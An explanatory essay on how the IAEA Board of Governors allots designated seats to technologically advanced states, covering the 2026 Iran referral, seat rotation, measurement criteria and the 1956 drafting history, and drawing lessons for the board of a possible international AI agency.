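# Reserved seats for technologically advanced states on the IAEA Board of Governors, and what they suggest for an international AI agency

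## What is the IAEA Board of Governors, and what does a seat on it give a state?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its membership reached 182 states when Timor-Leste joined in September 2026, as allAfrica reported. Every member has a place in the General Conference, which meets yearly. Between those meetings, a Board of Governors of 35 states takes most of the agency's decisions. Thirteen of the 35 seats go to states that the Board itself counts among the most advanced in nuclear technology.

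Those thirteen seats are also relevant to the design of an international AI agency, a treaty body that would verify limits on the most capable AI systems. No such agency exists, but anyone drafting its treaty would have to decide which states sit on its board, and the IAEA has given seats for mastery of a dangerous technology for nearly seventy years. It is harder to know whether a board could instead give standing to states that restrain such a technology.

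### Promoting and checking

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition drawn from the agency's archives, traces the IAEA to President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, requires the agency to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

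The two jobs concern the same equipment. Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, while a weapon needs roughly 90 per cent. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can keep enriching it to the level a weapon needs. Other states therefore have reason to worry about a state that is advanced enough to help them with nuclear technology.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to monitor states' nuclear material. A state declares what material it holds and where, and keeps records. Inspectors visit, measure, take samples and compare what they find with the declaration. If material is missing, or if inspectors find traces of uranium at a site the state never declared, the state has to explain. Inspectors cannot stop a government from building a bomb, but they improve the odds that other governments learn of it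 in time.

Under the Statute alone, safeguards cover only the projects that the agency assists and anything else that states ask it to inspect. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, greatly expanded their scope. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In exchange, the treaty affirms these states' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate towards disarmament. The NPT came more than a decade after the Statute and is separate from it, so a state can belong to the IAEA, and sit on its Board, without having joined the NPT.

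A state shows restraint when it could build a dangerous capability and verifiably does not. A country with no reactors and no nuclear physicists is not showing restraint by having no bomb. If a country could build one but only assures its neighbours that it has not, they have little to rely on. Safeguards provide evidence, at least for the material and sites that inspectors can reach.

### What the Board decides

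On most matters of substance, the Board makes a proposal and the General Conference, where every member state has one vote, can only accept or refuse it.

| Matter | The Board | The General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Recommends it | Approves it, or returns it with recommendations |
| Director General, the head of the staff | Appoints for four years | Approves the appointment |
| New member states | Recommends them | Approves them |
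| Suspending a member for persistent violations | Recommends it | Decides by two-thirds majority |
| Safeguards agreements with states | Approves them | Has no vote |
| Breach of safeguards | Finds it and reports it to the UN | May discuss it, but has no vote on the report |
| Membership of the next Board | Designates 13 states | Elects 22 states |

The Board can act most independently when a state breaks its safeguards obligations. Inspectors report the breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The General Conference approves the agency's other reports to the UN, but the Statute expressly exempts this one. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off agency assistance and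 ask for the return of materials the agency supplied.

Each of the 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions require a simple majority of those present and voting. Approving the amount of the budget requires two thirds, and the Board can decide by simple majority to require two thirds for other kinds of question. Twenty-four members make a quorum. A state that owes at least two years' dues loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that the state could not avoid falling behind.

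### The Iran vote of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Diplomats at the closed-door meeting said that 23 members voted in favour and 3 against, with 8 abstentions (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board's 35th member did not vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Twenty-three is a majority of all 35 seats, so the resolution would have passed however the abstentions were counted.

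The dispute began with uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Before the attacks, as Murphy reported, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

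France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the resolution. They argued that the Statute makes reporting mandatory and that the Board had put it off at successive meetings to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, denied any non-compliance and argued that the attacks had caused the situation the Board was complaining of. Whichever side is right about the law, the report that the Statute appears to require came fifteen months after the finding, and a majority of the Board controlled the length of that delay.

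The Board had already voted twice to demand information on Iran's uranium stocks. The first demand passed in November 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. The second passed in June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). Board membership changes only at the end of the General Conference each September, so the same 35 states held seats for all three votes, though each count adds up to only 34. Between the first vote and the last, votes in favour rose by four and abstentions fell by four, even as the Board moved from demanding information to a formal referral. The abstaining states are the ones worth trying to persuade, because no state on the Board has a veto.

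A Board vote can put a state on the Security Council's agenda, but it does not itself impose sanctions. Russia and China could not stop the Board from referring Iran to the council, but each can veto almost anything the council might do in response. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes council action as unlikely for that reason. After the previous referral, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not.

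### Designated and elected seats

The outgoing Board designates 13 states for one-year terms, using a formula that combines technological rank with geography. It can designate the same state any number of times. The General Conference elects the other 22 states for two-year terms, with 11 seats opening each year, and a state finishing an elected term cannot run for the next one. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* ("The IAEA has elected 11 new countries to the Board of Governors") lists the states elected in September 2026: Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden.

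Those seats are scarce. Of the 182 members, thirteen are designated states and twelve are "arealess", which means that no area group has admitted them and they cannot stand for election. (The count of arealess states comes from the VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's history.) That leaves 157 states for eleven openings a year. If they took strict turns, each would sit for two years in about every fourteen. The real wait varies because the seats are allotted by area, and some areas have far more states per seat than others.

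Losing a seat when the term ends affects small states most. The Board may be one of the few places where a small state's vote on a question of war and peace counts as much as a great power's. Niger's vote on Iran, for example, counted as much as China's. After its term, the state may not have a vote again for a decade or more. Other governments know when it will leave and can wait until then.

A large state has other ways to be heard, so the benefit of always being on the Board is continuity. It does not have to campaign or trade favours to return, and it can follow a case from beginning to end. A state whose elected term ended in September 2025 had voted on the finding against Iran but had no vote on the referral, while a state that joined that month could vote only on the referral. A state that the Board designated in both years voted on both.

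No legal guarantee makes these seats permanent. Each designation lapses after a year unless the Board renews it, although Mayhew notes that delegates negotiating the Statute in 1956 already spoke of "permanent seats". In 1977 the Board declined to renew South Africa's designation.

### Influence, information and rank

A seat gives a state influence over what the agency does. Board members can vote, and they can also help shape draft texts, since a text needs a majority of the votes cast and so has to suit more than the few states that propose it. They also have some control over the Director General, though how much is open to dispute. In November 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, wrote to Board members proposing Alexei Ferapontov, a Russian official under Ukrainian sanctions, as one of his deputies. Ukraine's foreign minister called the choice unacceptable. Grossi replied that staffing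 was a matter for him, according to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026). Both sides can cite the Statute, which makes the Director General responsible for appointing staff and, in the same sentence, places him under the Board's control.

A seat gives a government information from attending the Board's meetings. In February 1988 the Philippines asked the Board to let other IAEA members attend as observers without a vote. According to an IAEA record of the debate, it argued that all members are sovereign equals, that they deserve a hearing before the Board settles matters such as the budget, and that the Board's limits on outsiders were unique among international organisations. This request to attend without a vote is good evidence that states value access for its own sake.

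However, the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Iran held no seat in September 2026, yet its ambassador addressed the Board on the day of the vote and put his government's objections to the members directly (Najafi, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, 2026). Confidential papers also don't stay confidential for long. The agency circulated a restricted report on Iran to member states on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press was quoting it within days (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). The remaining advantage for Board members is mostly timing. They see draft resolutions while the wording is still open (Kommersant noted that the June 2026 draft on Iran went to all 35 members), and they hear how other governments argue behind closed doors.

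The third benefit is status, meaning a state's rank in the eyes of other states, as distinct from its material power or its influence on decisions. By designating a state for a seat each year, other governments recognise it as one of the most advanced. This is in tension with the Statute's principle that all members are sovereign equals, as delegates noticed early on. In 1956, when the drafters considered reserving a further class of seats for the main producers of nuclear material, Denmark warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt wanted any country that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it.

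Elected and designated members of the Board have the same vote and receive the same papers. Designation also gives a state recognition as technologically advanced and the prospect of staying on the Board. The effects of these two benefits are hard to separate, because a state that never leaves the Board also gains influence over time. A government that fights for a designated seat may want the recognition, or it may only want to avoid periods without a vote.

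## How does the Board decide which states are "most advanced"?

Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board must designate the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". Source materials are chiefly natural uranium and thorium. The Statute does not define "advanced" or require anyone to measure it. In practice, the Chair of the Board consults governments and the Board agrees on thirteen names, nearly all of them unchanged from the year before.

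### The formula in Article VI.A

The version of Article VI.A now in force lists eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. Filling the Board takes three steps.

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology anywhere in the world.
2. For each area that contains none of those ten, the outgoing Board also designates the most advanced member of that area.
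3. The General Conference elects 22 more members. Twenty of these seats belong to particular areas: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to South East Asia and the Pacific and to the Far East. The other two seats float. One can go to the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other can go to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

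North America has no elected seats, but both of its members, Canada and the United States, hold designated ones. The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference meets, and it usually does so in June. States therefore know who holds the designated seats before they vote on the elected ones in September.

The number of designated seats can vary under the Statute, which gives one to each of the ten most advanced states and one more to each area that contains none of those ten. The total is thirteen when the ten lie in five of the eight areas. A 1999 amendment would change these numbers, but it has never entered into force.

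### The Boards of 2025–26 and 2026–27

Press reports on Board elections tend to name only the eleven states that the General Conference has just elected. The Board names the designated states in a one-page memorandum that it sends to the Conference beforehand. For 2025–26, this is the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025). Comparing it with the list of all 35 members that the IAEA (2025) published after that September's vote shows which kind of seat each state holds.

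| Area | Designated 2025–26 | Elected, sitting 2025–26 | Designated 2026–27 (expected) | Elected, sitting 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | None | Canada, United States | None |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal | France, Germany, United Kingdom and one other | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
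| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia, Lithuania, Romania | Russia | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger, Togo | South Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | India | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand | Australia | Malaysia, New Zealand |
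| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | China, Japan | Philippines |
| Total | 13 | 22 | 13 | 22 |

India is in the designated column for 2025–26 because the Board had designated it the year before and it was not among the eleven states elected in September 2025.

In June 2026, the Board again included Russia in its designations for 2026–27. In a statement to that meeting, the European Union (2026) called it "unacceptable" for a designated member to keep violating another member's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1. The other entries in that column are inferences from the two previous years and from which states have since taken elected seats.

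The columns for elected members match the quotas in the Statute once the floating seats are added. In 2025–26, Africa had one member above its fixed number, and so did the Middle East and South Asia region. In September 2026, Africa went back to four, and South East Asia and the Pacific rose from one to two.

The Board does not name the ten "most advanced" states, but one can infer most of them from the formula. The second step gives an area at most one seat, and only if none of the ten is there, so when an area has two or more designated states, all of them must be among the ten. On the 2025–26 Board, these are Canada and the United States; China and Japan; and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. That leaves two places among the ten for the other five designated states, which are Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. Russia presumably has one, and India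 is the most likely to have the other, which would mean that Brazil, South Africa and Australia got their seats in the second step.

By this reading, the Board ranked the Netherlands among the ten most advanced nuclear states in the world. A year earlier, the Board designated Belgium but not the Netherlands, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024). Belgium is unlikely to have dropped out of the top ten in the same year that the Netherlands entered it. South Korea held neither a designated nor an elected seat in 2025–26, although it runs more than twenty power reactors and the Netherlands runs one.

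The formula gives Western Europe a reason to defend its fourth place among the world's ten. If the Board decided that Brazil belonged there instead of the Netherlands, Latin America would no longer need a regional pick. Western Europe would lose a seat without Latin America gaining one, so the number of designated seats would fall to twelve and the Board would shrink to 34.

### Taking turns

Argentina and Brazil have found a way to both stay on the Board. The Statute's bar on consecutive elected terms applies only "in the same category", so a state can move from an elected seat to a designated one, or back, without a break.

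The swap works because two one-year designations last as long as one elected term. The Board designated Brazil in 2024 and again in 2025, while Argentina served an elected term from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 Argentina could not run again, and Brazil won an elected seat, which left Latin America's designated seat free for Argentina.

The arrangement appears to be as old as the agency. Mayhew lists the Board's full membership for 1957, 1963 and 1973. Brazil held the designated seat and Argentina an elected one in 1957. They had switched places by 1963 and switched back by 1973. Three years of membership lists can't establish that the two states alternated regularly in between, but together with the current Board, they fit a long-running alternation much better than a technological race in which the two states keep overtaking each other.

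The Statute does not require the swap. The arrangement needs the consent of the Board, which makes the designations, and of the other Latin American states, because by custom each area group decides whose turn it is for an elected seat. It leaves those other states four of Latin America's five elected seats, since one always goes to whichever of the two countries is not designated.

In Western Europe, France, Germany and the United Kingdom kept their designated seats in both 2024 and 2025, and other states share the fourth. Italy held it in 1973, Belgium in 2024–25 and the Netherlands in 2025–26. Belgium stayed on the Board after giving up the seat because the General Conference elected it to a two-year term in September 2025. Italy was also on the 2025–26 Board as an elected member. The Board's memoranda show that the fourth seat changes hands, but two consecutive years are too few to establish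 how many states share it or in what order.

Being designated "most advanced" therefore brings less recognition to some states than to others. The United States and China are designated every year, but whether Belgium or Argentina is designated depends partly on whose turn it is.

### A list in alphabetical order

The Board does not publish a ranking, if it has one. Mayhew notes that only the first memorandum, in 1957, distinguished the states designated as the most advanced in the world, which then had five seats, from those designated as the most advanced in their areas. The 2024 and 2025 memoranda cite Article VI.A.1 and list the states alphabetically, with no scores, reasons or categories.

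In 1994, when the agency asked its members for comments on Article VI, several governments complained about how the Board chose the most advanced states. Their replies are in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). Chile said the criteria were vague and lacked transparency. South Korea wanted a clearer criterion and a clearer process. Mexico asked for objective criteria that would "eliminate any doubts and confusion". The chairman of a working group on the article asked members whether the Board should set out the two categories of designated states each year. Some wanted more openness, while others preferred not to tamper with "a working and proven system".

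In June 1994 the Board asked the working group whether its practice of designating members alphabetically conformed to the Statute. The practice seems to mean that the Board approves a single alphabetical list, rather than naming the ten most advanced states first and the regional picks second. There is a good legal case for using two stages, because the Board can't tell which areas need a regional pick until it has named the ten.

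A successor group considered the question the following year. Its report, the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), described the choice of criteria as "very complex and difficult" and found the alphabetical practice satisfactory "at least for the time being". The report did not say whether the practice, which the Board still follows, conformed to the Statute.

Other proposals in the 1995 report suggest that governments often begin with the states they want to seat and adjust the category to fit. Five delegations supported raising the number of globally advanced members from ten to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would fill the two new places. In 1984, when China joined the agency, the Board had similarly recommended increasing the number from nine to ten to make room for it. China may well have deserved a place on any reasonable measure,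 but if the category had been a true ranking of nine states, China would have displaced one of them.

### Attempts to measure advancement

In 1988 an informal working group under a Brazilian chairman described six ways to divide Board seats among the areas. An area's share could depend on its number of states, its population, its development of nuclear power, its capacity for nuclear research, its production of source material, or its members' dues to the agency.

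The choice of criterion strongly affects how seats are distributed. According to figures in the 1995 report, the Western states, including those of North America, made up 27 of the agency's 125 members and held 11 of the 35 Board seats. Africa had 28 members and five and a third seats, counting its share of a floating seat. If seats had been allocated by number of members, Africa and the Western states would each have had between seven and eight. Allocation by financial contribution would instead have favored the richest states, since they pay the most. The group concluded, in a passage that Mayhew quotes, that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor".

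Combining several factors requires weights, and Belgium gave the 1995 group a weighted set of criteria that Aamodt, Binner and Böhm had drawn up in 1989. They had extended a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, Haefele and Marshall, and took into account suggestions from countries competing for designation. Under the 1989 criteria, an assessor gives each state a mark of up to 7 on each of seven items, multiplies each mark by the item's weight, and adds up the results.

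| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power production and industrial capability | 7 |
| Fuel cycle, including enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing and waste | 7 |
| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 |
| Nuclear research | 5 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 |
| Other applications, such as medicine and agriculture | 3 |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 |

The weights add up to 31, so a perfect score is 217. Producing source materials is the only activity that Article VI.A mentions by name, yet uranium production has the lowest weight. The top mark for uranium production adds 7 points to a state's score, the same as one extra mark for nuclear power.

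Under the scheme's guidelines, assessors should treat states with similar scores as essentially equal. This is a reasonable argument for taking turns. If Argentina and Brazil are about equally advanced, alternating between them may be fairer than giving one of them the seat permanently because it scored a few points more. The argument is weaker for the fourth Western European seat, because the comparison there should include every state in the world outside the top nine, including South Korea, and not only the neighbours who share the seat.

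A small change in the weights can change which state ranks higher. Suppose one state has a large fleet of reactors but cannot enrich uranium, and scores 7 for nuclear power and 3 for the fuel cycle. Another has few reactors but a large enrichment plant, and scores 3 and 7. If their other scores are the same, they tie, because the scheme gives both items a weight of 7. Raising the weight of nuclear power to 8 would put the first state ahead by four points, while raising the fuel cycle to 8 instead would put the second ahead by four. The real choice between South Korea, which has many reactors, and the Netherlands, which has a commercial enrichment plant, is similar.

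### The expert group of 1995–97

In June 1995 the Board asked an expert group, open to all member states, to study the criteria for designation. Two successive Japanese ambassadors led its consultations. By 1997 the group had a long list of criteria and indicators, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces.

| Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors; generating capacity, in total and per head; nuclear share of electricity; research reactors and criticality facilities; fast breeder and other advanced reactors; years of operating experience; ability to design, build, upgrade and decommission reactors and to make their main components; technology transfers |
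| Source material and fuel cycle | Uranium production and exploration; processing of low-grade ore; conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication; heavy water and other moderators; reprocessing and recycling of plutonium; treatment, storage and disposal of waste |
| Radiation protection and safety | An effective and independent regulator; adherence to safety conventions and use of IAEA standards; monitoring; staff training |
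| Research and development | Published papers; research budget, in total and as a share of national income; researchers with doctorates; patents; university and institute programmes |
| Nuclear applications | Production, handling and use of radioisotopes; uses in medicine, food irradiation, agriculture, hydrology, geology, environmental monitoring and industry |
| International collaboration | Training courses hosted; trainees received; experts lent to the agency; financial contributions to the agency (disputed) |
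| Safeguards and non-proliferation (disputed) | Membership of the NPT; a comprehensive safeguards agreement; membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone; adherence to export guidelines for nuclear suppliers; commitment to peaceful uses; commitment to universal disarmament |

The group sorted the indicators by how easy they are to measure. Some are quantities, such as the number of reactors or the tonnes of fuel a state reprocesses each year. An assessor could give a yes-or-no answer or a grade for others, such as whether a state has an independent regulator. The group thought only commitment to peaceful uses and commitment to disarmament would be hard to assess.

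The list does not include weapons. In 1995, the director of the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute had accepted that building and delivering a bomb takes great technical skill, but argued that it should not count towards a seat in an agency concerned with peaceful uses. Whether a state should earn credit for renouncing weapons was more contentious, and the group recorded divided views on the whole category of safeguards and non-proliferation.

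In 1997 the Board's chairman reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but the group seemed unable to agree on their weights. Governments had obvious reasons to disagree. In their 1994 comments, Ukraine pointed to its 14 reactors, South Korea proposed skill in designing, building and running power plants, and India preferred the number of nuclear installations, total scientific manpower and expertise across the fuel cycle, with population as a further factor. Each of these states could expect to do well on the measures it proposed. Even among indicators under the same heading, total generating capacity favours large countries, while capacity per head and the nuclear share of electricity can favour small ones.

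The chairman doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible". He proposed that outgoing Boards use the unweighted list as guidelines, but this was part of a wider package on Article VI that failed. Mayhew finds no comparable attempt since. Unweighted guidelines might have obliged the Board to give reasons for its choices, but they would rarely have determined which state it chose. From the same list, one government could have cited enrichment in favour of the Netherlands and another could have cited reactors in favour of South Korea.

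## Why did the founders reserve seats for advanced states?

The founders first meant the reserved seats for donors. Under Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, states with stocks of fissile material would give some of it to a new agency, which would distribute it to other members for peaceful use. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, identified only four states that produced such material in quantity: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Canada. A few others could offer uranium or technical skill, but most members would mainly receive help. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, the drafters gave the Board most of the agency's powers because a handful of states would make nearly all the contributions, and those states wrote the early drafts.

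### A board of contributors

In March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador a first outline of the agency. Under this outline, the main contributors would sit on the Board and might have special voting privileges on matters such as who received fissile material. Talks with the Soviet Union made little progress, so the United States drafted a statute with seven friendly governments that had advanced programmes or raw materials: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

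The negotiators considered and rejected two stronger forms of privilege. The first was to weight each state's vote by its contributions, but they could not find a workable way to compare contributions of different materials, such as mined uranium and enriched uranium. The second was to give the most advanced states permanent seats, but nobody could devise criteria that would hold for the long term. Designating states for a year at a time avoids that problem, at least in theory, because each outgoing Board can revise the list. Bechhoefer and Stein still expected the five most advanced states to have "what amounts in fact to a permanent membership" for as long as they kept their lead.

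The August 1955 draft proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissile material, and five to the principal producers and contributors of source materials. The General Conference would elect only six.

The United States sent this draft to 84 governments, and about forty sent comments. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. Several developing countries could accept seats for the main contributors but not a second reserved class for uranium producers. Burma thought the producers' class could lead to a "monopoly", and the same class prompted Denmark's warning about "groups of unequal status". Egypt's demand for proof of superiority was more practical, but the drafters never acted on it.

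In July 1955 the Soviet Union insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the agency, but by October it was proposing that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council become permanent members of the Board. India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania would be added to the first Board. This proposal would have tied the reserved seats to great-power rank, which is easier to establish than technical advancement and even harder to lose.

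### India's formula

The eight drafting governments then invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join them, and the twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in a confidential report that the Board was the most difficult issue of the talks. The United States wanted "technically qualified responsible members" to hold a majority on the Board, while India and the Soviet Union wanted geography to count for more. Five uranium producers (Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Portugal and South Africa) insisted that any formula protect their places.

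Belgium and India argued opposite sides at the same session, on 17 March. According to Mayhew, Belgium argued that there would be no agency without the producers of source material, so they should sit on the Board "as a right accruing to them as producers". India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, which would create "in the atomic age a colonial situation" as bad as any before it.

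Belgium's argument was about what states contribute to the agency, while India was worried about the Board's power over states that depended on it. Under the draft, the agency could require a country that received its help to hand over surplus plutonium from its reactors. India feared that a Board of suppliers could use such powers to decide indefinitely which countries got nuclear fuel, and might do so for political or commercial reasons. An advanced state's expertise does not answer that objection and, if anything, gives the state more commercial interests to protect.

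Four days later the meeting adjourned for private consultations, which lasted almost a month. India had been the first to propose dividing the world into eight regions, and it eventually broke the deadlock with a formula that combined these regions with technical rank. Under the formula, most parts of the world would have a designated member as well as an elected one. The regions were close to today's eight areas, except that the Middle East shared a region with Africa and South Asia had one to itself. The final text changed only two of the names, from South America to Latin America and from East Asia to the Far East.

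India benefited from its own regional map because, with South Asia as a separate area, it could expect a designated seat without ranking among the top five in the world.

The United States and eight other delegations accepted the formula on condition that the Board gain two more seats. One was for a supplier of technical assistance, which they expected to be a Western European country. The General Conference would fill the other, presumably with a Latin American country. India objected that the additions upset the geographic balance. It voted against the first and abstained on both the second and the formula as a whole. The resulting Board had 23 members, 13 designated and 10 elected.

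Wadsworth told Dulles that the United States had "reluctantly departed" from its plan for a small board of contributors, but reassured him that at least 13 of the larger board's 23 members could be counted on to work with the United States. Most of the friendly states he listed would hold designated seats. The official case for these seats was that the agency needed members with materials and expertise, but they also helped Washington secure a majority.

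### Ability to contribute

The early drafts required a state to contribute to the agency before it could hold a reserved seat. The twelve-state group dropped this requirement, and the final text has no equivalent. Article VI of the original Statute, printed in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), already used today's "most advanced" test for most of the designated seats, so a state could qualify for one of these seats without giving the agency any uranium.

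Denmark and Iran tried to restore the link between contributions and seats when more than eighty states met in New York in September and October 1956 to settle the Statute. They proposed that the Board consider contributions when it designated members. The Danish delegate claimed that nobody present would want an advanced state on the Board if it was unwilling to contribute. The Philippine delegate made a similar point about the uranium producers, whose output would not help the agency if they kept it. South Africa's W. C. du Plessis replied that it would be difficult to value contributions, or even to decide which transactions counted as contributions. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment.

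Du Plessis had a point, since the same difficulty had already prevented the adoption of weighted voting. But a state's level of advancement was no easier to measure, and governments still had not agreed on how to do it in 1997. The test that remained in use had a political advantage because states that passed it had to do nothing further.

Neither the early drafts nor the final text required a state to forgo nuclear weapons to hold a seat. Of the five states that first held seats as the world's most advanced, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom already had nuclear weapons, and France tested one in 1960. Canada was the only one of the five that never built its own.

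India came closest to proposing a rule on weapons. At the New York conference, its delegate suggested that any state with a military nuclear programme should be ineligible for the agency's help. He argued that even if the agency's material went only to civilian reactors, it would free the state's own material for bombs. The rule would not have affected these states' seats on the Board, and the leading weapon states did not expect to need assistance anyway.

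The contribution requirement might have rewarded nuclear powers for giving up some material they could otherwise have used in bombs. Eisenhower had hoped that donations to the agency would draw fissile material out of weapons stockpiles. The effect would probably have been small, because a donor could keep producing more. Washington had also told Moscow in May 1954 that the plan was not meant to control atomic weapons. Still, once the drafters replaced contributions with capability, a nuclear power could hold a seat without giving up any of its stockpile.

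### The first Board

The states that had negotiated the formula defended it together in New York. James Wadsworth called it a "finely balanced compromise" and said that changing any part would affect the whole. The Soviet delegate also urged the conference to accept it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, said that his government would support the article despite its reservations, because reopening one part would lead other states to reopen other parts. The conference approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

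Critics won two concessions. The General Conference would consider a general review of the Statute at its fifth annual session, and Asian, African and Latin American states would fill all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission. The twelve negotiating states held the other places on this temporary body, which would designate the first 13 members of the Board. The General Conference elected the other ten members in October 1957.

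| Kind of seat | Seats | First members |
|---|---|---|
| Designated: most advanced in the world | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Designated: most advanced in an area with none of those five | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Designated: other producers of source materials | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Designated: supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
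| Elected: one from each area except North America | 7 | Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Romania, South Korea |
| Elected: from any area | 3 | Guatemala, Peru, Turkey |

Eleven of the twelve states that negotiated the formula received designated seats under it. The exception, Belgium, only had to wait its turn. In April 1956, more than a year before the Preparatory Commission made the designations, Wadsworth had already named ten of the thirteen states. For the other three, he expected Belgium or Portugal, Czechoslovakia or Poland, and probably a Scandinavian country. He was right about all of them. The drafters evidently knew which states they wanted on the Board and wrote the criteria to include them.

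Some capable states resented being left out. In its confidential account of the agency's first meetings, the United States Delegation (1958) reported that 36 delegations had sat largely idle and uninformed while the Board met in closed session. The Netherlands said it would pay its compulsory dues but give nothing more until it saw what role states outside the Board would have. The founders had reserved seats to attract contributions, but the Board's closed meetings gave the Netherlands, a technically able state, a reason to withhold some.

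### Why the uranium producers took turns

The second class of designated seats existed because some states could not qualify under the eight-area system. Of the five uranium producers that had demanded protection, Australia, Brazil and South Africa could each qualify as the most advanced state in their own area, but Belgium and Portugal could not. Both were in Western Europe, which would get no separate regional pick because France and the United Kingdom were already among the top five. Czechoslovakia and Poland had the same problem in Eastern Europe because the Soviet Union was also in the top five.

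Article VI.A.2 therefore named these four countries and reserved two seats for them. No state could hold one of these seats two years in a row, so the countries had to alternate in pairs. Czechoslovakia and Portugal served in 1957, so the Board had to choose Belgium and Poland in 1958. Czechoslovakia and Portugal held the seats again in 1963, consistent with a two-year cycle. The technical-assistance seat also had to go to a different state each year. Sweden held it first, and Norway held it in 1963.

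Listing countries by name meant the Board didn't have to argue about who qualified, but the list reflected the uranium market of 1956 and, as part of a treaty, was hard to change. Bechhoefer and Stein expected many more states to become large producers within five years. Belgium's uranium came mostly from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, yet the Statute still listed Belgium as a producer until a 1973 amendment abolished that category.

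South Africa did not have to rotate its Board seat with other states. *Into the Cold War*, a history of its nuclear programme, attributes its place among the original eight negotiators to its natural resources. The words "including the production of source materials" in Article VI then allowed uranium mining to count as a form of advancement. South Africa also had atomic research, which du Plessis described to the New York conference. Its area combined Africa with the Middle East and contained none of the world's five most advanced states, so South Africa only needed to be the most advanced state there.

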